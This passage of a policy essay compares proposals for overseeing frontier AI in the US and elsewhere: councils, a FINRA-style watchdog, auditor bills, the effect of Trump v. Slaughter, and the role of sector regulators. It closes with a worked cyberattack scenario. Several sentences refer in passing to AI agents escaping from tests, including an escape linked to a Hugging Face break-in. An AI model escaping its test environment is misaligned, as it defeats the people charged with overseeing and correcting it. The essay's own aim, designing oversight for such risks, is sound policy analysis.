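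| Jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own | 10 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with no incident-reporting duty of their own | 10 of 20 |
| Evaluation provisions that are binding | 6 of 136 |
| Jurisdictions whose evaluation body can act on what it finds | 1 of 11 |

The last row shows that Britain is typical in separating the testing of AI models from the power to act on the results. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, and only the EU's AI Office can act on its own findings. Governments may have good reasons for this separation, since a developer may be more open with a tester that cannot fine it. But another agency then needs the power to act on the results, and in most of these jurisdictions no agency has that power.

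The survey is inconsistent about South Korea. Its summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings list such a duty in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Whichever is correct, at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have this duty in their own law.

The counts describe legal texts, not practice, so they may make some governments look weaker than they are. Japan had no binding law in the survey, but an expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. The researchers also left out defence and national security, where governments may have powers they do not publish. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the proportions may not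 hold elsewhere. They based their four areas partly on EU law, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete.

Using existing regulators has clear advantages. Provisions for single sectors made up about a quarter of the total, and financial regulators produced many of the ones with real force, because they already supervise the firms concerned. But each regulator's reach is limited. Under South Korea's voluntary financial guidelines, for example, financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk. The report goes only to the financial supervisor, even if the same model is also failing in hospitals.

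The survey's most important finding for cross-domain risk is that no document created a body to combine reports from different developers and users. Every reporting duty the researchers found covers only matters under the reporting organisation's own control, so nobody receives the combined evidence of a failure that is visible only across several models or sectors. The EU comes closest to a complete system, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that even this system monitors one developer at a time.

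Other countries may still benefit from the EU's power over developers. Switzerland has little AI law of its own, and an expert who reviewed its results attributed this to the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU. If the AI Office makes a developer repair a model that it sells worldwide, the repair may also protect a hospital in Zurich or Chicago. But the developer can give detailed safety documents only to European authorities, so regulators elsewhere might not learn what had been wrong with the model.

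## Whether AI needs a council or an agency of its own

Before 2008, finance had many regulators but none responsible for the whole system, and governments later set up councils to fill that gap. AI oversight now has a similar gap, so several people have suggested doing the same.

The most direct copy of the Financial Stability Board is the Geotechnology Stability Board, proposed by Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes a board through which national authorities and standard-setters would pool their expertise, look for weak points and coordinate the response to a disruption. They would work closely with large technology companies, which Eurasia Group considers as important to geopolitical stability as the biggest banks are to financial stability.

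The outline mentions no power for the board to give orders, and few countries have an AI regulator that could carry out its decisions, as bank regulators do for the Financial Stability Board. "Geopolitical stability" is a much vaguer goal than a working financial system. The United States and China might each believe that stability requires their own country to lead.

### What the comparison with finance assumes

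Most of what financial-stability councils rely on existed before governments created the councils. Their members broadly share a goal, the important firms already have supervisors, and everyone uses common data and measures. Authorities have tools that act on the whole system, and a central bank can lend in a crisis.

A shared goal is harder to find in AI than in finance. FSOC's members disagree about a lot, but none of them gains from a banking collapse. If an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, a cybersecurity agency wants everyone to repair it, while an intelligence agency may want to keep it secret and use it against an adversary. The Commerce Department's own goals could conflict, because it promotes American exports and several bills would also have it decide which American models are too dangerous to release. Giving a council more power would not settle such conflicts. The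 council would need either a narrow goal that every member accepts, such as keeping banks, hospitals and power companies running, or someone above it who can choose between goals.

The assumption that firms already have a supervisor clearly fails for AI developers in the United States. FSOC could place AIG under the Federal Reserve, but a council that designated an AI developer would have no supervisor to place it under. The United States therefore needs a stronger body, because a council can only coordinate powers that regulators already have. In the EU, AI models mostly do have a supervisor, so a council that connected the AI Office with hospital, bank and energy regulators would make more sense there.

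Regulators can count how many hospitals use a model, much as the EU's financial authorities count technology contracts, but they cannot yet measure how dangerous the model is in a way that allows fair comparisons. If a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, or 30 per cent, the usual margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a regulator with a limit of 40 per cent couldn't be confident that the model was below it. Nor could the regulator fairly compare that score with another developer's score on different tasks. Bank capital, by contrast, is measured in money, which regulators can add up across firms. To measure danger, AI needs a different kind of body, one that develops tests before anyone relies on them. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, one bill in Congress would start this work by having the Commerce Department's AI testing centre track how well AI systems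 can do AI research.

A regulator could act on the whole system by delaying a release while users repair their software, or by requiring critical services to keep a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model. But these tools are less flexible than a capital buffer, which an authority can raise slowly and cut in a day. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Creating such tools takes legislation, which is another argument for a stronger body.

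AI has no close equivalent of a lender of last resort. The Federal Reserve could rescue AIG because AIG was short of dollars, which a central bank can create. If a widely used model goes down, its users need computing capacity and a substitute that works. Suppose three developers handle 40, 30 and 30 per cent of requests, and the largest fails. Each of the others would immediately have to handle 50 per cent, two-thirds more than before. A government could pay for spare capacity, but customers' systems would also have to work with another model. If an attack destroys records, there may be nothing to lend. This calls for more prevention and for users that can manage without the model, and a central AI agency isn't obviously the best body to prepare those users.

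### A watchdog that the industry pays for

The best-developed proposal for a new US body also draws on financial regulation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund and that polices them under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

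In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily share their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers, though companies that agree to slow down together may need protection from antitrust law.

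Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog to be running before the end of 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing by mid-July. The plan was partly a response to AI companies' complaints about unpredictable government orders, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear who would pay for the new body or what the SEC's oversight of it would involve. The executive order to create it stalled in August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Under a later White House accord, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model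 safety'*, 2026).

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work, but that it would depend on five things Hassabis leaves partly open: independence, secrecy, legitimacy, access and measurement. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, so they know the government's side of testing well.

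Their concern about independence comes from the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in 2008. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public than industry members on its board, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would not let any AI company fund the writing of standards. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and organisations with a record of public-interest work would do the testing. This seems better than relying on the board's composition, though neutral donors would have to keep paying every year.

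Unlike FINRA's examinations, an AI tester's work could reveal new ways to attack a power grid, so its files would attract foreign spies. But if the government classified every finding, hospitals would not learn what they needed to repair. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The hospital regulator would also need to know what its hospitals should do and by when.

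Each developer now decides, for each release, whether to grant access. Nguyen and colleagues would tie companies' funding to access over several years and include models that developers use only internally. This would be better than a review 30 days before release, which could easily come too late for an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

One proposal for measurement is to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model. Its proponents admit that early results are provisional. But a company can follow a good process and still build something dangerous, so a process certificate is a weak basis for deciding to block a release, and probably also for deciding to allow one.

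Other countries are more likely to rely on the results if they see the body producing them as legitimate. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because officials in Brussels or Seoul may not trust a body that American companies pay for. They also want the body to examine harms such as loss of privacy. Tirole's argument for narrow missions counts against this wider remit, since a body that must assess hacking, privacy and inequality could neglect whichever is hardest to measure. Separate funding for each kind of assessment would help, but wouldn't remove the need to choose between them.

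### Auditors, licences and a new department

Congress has considered several ways to create an AI regulator. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which centered on licensed private auditors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large frontier developers would have to hire an auditor within a year and then every six months, and give it unredacted documents. The auditor would check whether the developer obeyed the law and took adequate precautions against catastrophe. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each continuing violation.

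The draft also had a better definition of a reportable incident than California's law, because it didn't require anyone to have been harmed. Developers would have to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

But these duties would have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so each developer would have had only about five regular audits. For the same three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, removing the states as a backup just as an untested federal system was starting. The draft did budget $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is more than ten times what FSOC approved for its own small offices.

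Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, a quick turnaround for Congress according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" among the incidents that developers must report, a category that would probably cover agents that escape from a test.

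Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed going further. The bill they discussed would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block an unsafe model (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and published no text. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

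Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the most drastic change. His bill would ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced models and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. A department could combine expertise now spread over many agencies, but hiring staff would take time. A pause in the United States would not stop foreign developers or make existing models safer. In September, no vote was scheduled on this bill or on two rival bills from Republican senators, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

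By December attention had shifted to three bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve.

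SAFE best addresses the problem of access, and it was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. But apart from emergency powers to stop a model, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

A requirement to test models works only if the agency can test them in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a framework that requires a government test but lets the developer release the model if the test isn't finished by a deadline. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a team needs 30 days to test one. Two teams can test 24 models a year, which is more than the 20 released. But if four models arrive in the same month, two will reach the deadline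 untested. A licence avoids this because an untested model has to wait, but a slow agency then delays safe models too.

### A board on the accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that any government agency can do the job. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have much of the machinery they need, such as safety frameworks, outside testers and internal review committees. Microsoft's sensitive-uses review has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But companies can't supply an independent check that they followed their own procedures.

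He models his proposed AI board on the one that sets international accounting standards. Professional bodies founded an international committee to write those standards in 1973. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the committee became a full-time board whose members had left their firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The AI board would write standards for developers, and auditors would check whether each developer met them.

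This design would protect the people who write standards from both the companies and the president. Other governments could also adopt the standards without accepting a foreign regulator. But accounting took 28 years to reach that degree of independence, even with centuries of bookkeeping to build on. An auditor can compare a bank balance with the bank's own records, but there is no comparable record of what a model will do when someone tries to misuse it. The board would also have no power to stop a release, so governments would still have to decide what happens to a company that fails its audit.

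| Proposal | Could it stop a release? | Who would oversee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | The outline mentions no such power | Participating governments |
| FINRA-style body | Not at first; later, models would have to pass its tests | A federal agency |
| Great American AI Act draft | Only if a court granted an injunction | Commerce Department |
| Senate talks | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Not settled |
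| MONITOR, revised FRONTIER and SAFE | Yes | Commerce Department |
| Sanders bill | Yes, through the ban and the pause | A new department |
| Accounting-style board | No | A foundation, with regulators vetting members |

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Almost all the American proposals that could stop a release depend on officials whom the president can now dismiss. Congress could once try to avoid this by creating a commission whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court largely ended that option in June 2026.

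In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this protection violated the Constitution and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

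Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. An agency that carries out a law against private parties uses that power, so the president must be able to remove the people who run it. The commission used it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies itself and suing them in federal court. The same reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI agency that set standards, punished violations or blocked releases.

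Roberts also argued, quoting an earlier judgment, that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." If the president controls all the regulators, voters know whom to blame when a danger falls between them. This argument is close to Tirole's objection to giving one goal to many agencies.

The ruling may also make coordination easier. A president can tell the energy, trade and securities regulators to share what they know about a model or to adopt a common rule, and can replace a commissioner who refuses. FSOC's members are also more exposed to such pressure. The main exception is the chair of the Federal Reserve, because the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*.

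But the more easily a president can make agencies act together, the less useful they are as checks on one another. By Landau's arithmetic, three independent agencies that each miss 40 per cent of dangers would together catch about 94 per cent. If the president wants silence on one danger in five and all three agencies obey, that falls to 75 per cent. A president can also turn all three against a company that has displeased the White House.

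Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority, before a commission acts. A president could then stop an AI commission from acting by leaving seats empty. This would let every model through if developers may release a model unless the commission objects, but it would block every model if each release needs a licence.

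Gadinis goes slightly too far when he writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The Court said that some bodies have no executive power, and mentioned "investigative and informative" work as a possible example. Congress might therefore be able to protect an AI testing body from White House control if it only investigates and publishes, while leaving the decision to block a model to an official under the president. This would at least make a bad result harder to ignore quietly. Such a body might not be able to force a developer to hand over a model, because that begins to look like enforcing a law against a private party.

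A FINRA-style body would be only partly protected from the president, who would not appoint its board but could remove the SEC commissioners who supervise it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling would upset expert bodies such as the SEC (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### The case for keeping sector regulators in charge

One of the usual reasons for creating a separate AI agency is to keep technical decisions away from politics, and *Trump v. Slaughter* weakens that reason. If a new agency would be no more independent than the existing ones, its supporters have to show that it would have more expertise or more useful powers.

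Existing regulators know much more about what happens after a model fails. Since nobody can lend a hospital a substitute for a broken model, the hospital needs to be able to treat patients without one. A health regulator knows which wards can wait, and it can require paper procedures, drills and spare equipment and check that they work. These precautions help no matter what caused the failure, even if it was a faulty security update unrelated to AI.

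Sector regulators may also have more influence over AI developers than their formal powers give them, because they supervise the developers' customers. Suppose a developer sells $30 billion of services a year, including $3 billion each to the banking, hospital and power sectors. If the bank regulator lets banks use only models that an independent tester has examined, the developer risks losing a tenth of its sales if it refuses testing. If all three regulators adopt the same condition, it risks losing nearly a third. The regulators could do this with joint rules if their existing laws let them set conditions on suppliers. But the threat is strongest before firms depend on a model, because no regulator can credibly tell hospitals to stop using something they can't work without.

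A new agency would also be unusually open to influence from the companies it regulated. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. These companies employ many of the people who understand the models, and could hire the agency's best staff. A bank regulator supervises many firms and has no particular reason to please an AI developer. It may side with its banks against a developer, as when Bailey asked governments for safer releases.

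The new agency could also approve a model by mistake, because tests of frontier models are immature. Other regulators might be less careful once the agency had approved a model, so a mistake could expose banks, hospitals and power companies at the same time. If each regulator sets its own conditions, a mistake by one may stay within its sector, though this advantage shrinks if they all rely on the same tests.

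Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework shows how Congress could build on existing institutions. NIST would write enforceable standards with other relevant agencies, and independent auditors would have to confirm that a model met them before its release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Sector regulators could contribute their expertise without each building a laboratory, but someone would still have to enforce the standards against developers.

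There is therefore a strong case for relying on sector regulators for recovery and for decisions about how AI is used. But even acting together, they can do little about criminal users, work inside a developer's laboratory, or developers with no customers in their sectors.

### One model with a new way to break in

An example shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose a developer finishes a model and plans to release it 30 days later. The model can break into maintenance software that banks, hospitals and power companies use. The software's maker can supply a patch as soon as it learns of the flaw. Banks need 20 days after a warning to install the patch, power companies need 40 and hospitals need 60.

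Suppose first that a council of regulators exists, modelled on FSOC but with health, energy and cybersecurity agencies as members. It has no laboratory, so it depends on what the developer tells it. If the developer reports the danger on day 10, all three sectors get the same warning that day, and the banks finish just in time for the release. The council can ask the developer to wait for the hospitals but can't force it to. If the developer says nothing, the council may learn of the danger only from the first attacks, say on day 35.

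A standards body that tests the model in a voluntary review might find the capability on day 20, but the developer could still release the model on day 30. An agency with the power to block releases might find the capability on the same day and order the developer to wait.

| | Warning reaches hospitals | Release | Hospitals finish repairs | Days hospitals are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, with early notice | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 70 | 40 |
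| Council, without notice | Day 35 | Day 30 | Day 95 | 65 |
| Standards body, voluntary review | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 80 | 50 |
| Agency that warns other regulators | Day 20 | Day 80 | Day 80 | 0 |
| Agency that keeps the finding secret | Day 80 | Day 80 | Day 140 | 60 |

The agency does best if it shares what it finds. If it keeps the finding secret and lets the developer release the model on day 80 with new safeguards, the hospitals won't have started their repairs and will be at risk if anyone gets around the safeguards. An agency with strong powers over developers could therefore do worse than a weak council that heard about the danger early. The standards body's figure also assumes that it is allowed to warn the hospitals, which a secrecy rule could prevent.

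The agency would have to defend a 50-day delay in court. The *MetLife* judgment suggests that a list of everyone who uses the maintenance program might not be enough, and that the agency would need some estimate of the damage. Only regulators who know how hospitals and power companies would cope could provide that estimate.

The delay also protects hospitals only until another developer releases a similar model, and competitors can be close behind. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a foreign developer released a model with the same capability on day 60, the hospitals would be exposed for 20 days despite the agency's order, which is still better than the 50 days under the voluntary review.

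If the health regulator had already prepared hospitals to install urgent repairs in 20 days instead of 60, they would have finished by day 30 under a council with early notice and by day 40 under the standards body. Even with no notice before the first attacks, they would have been exposed for 25 days instead of 65.
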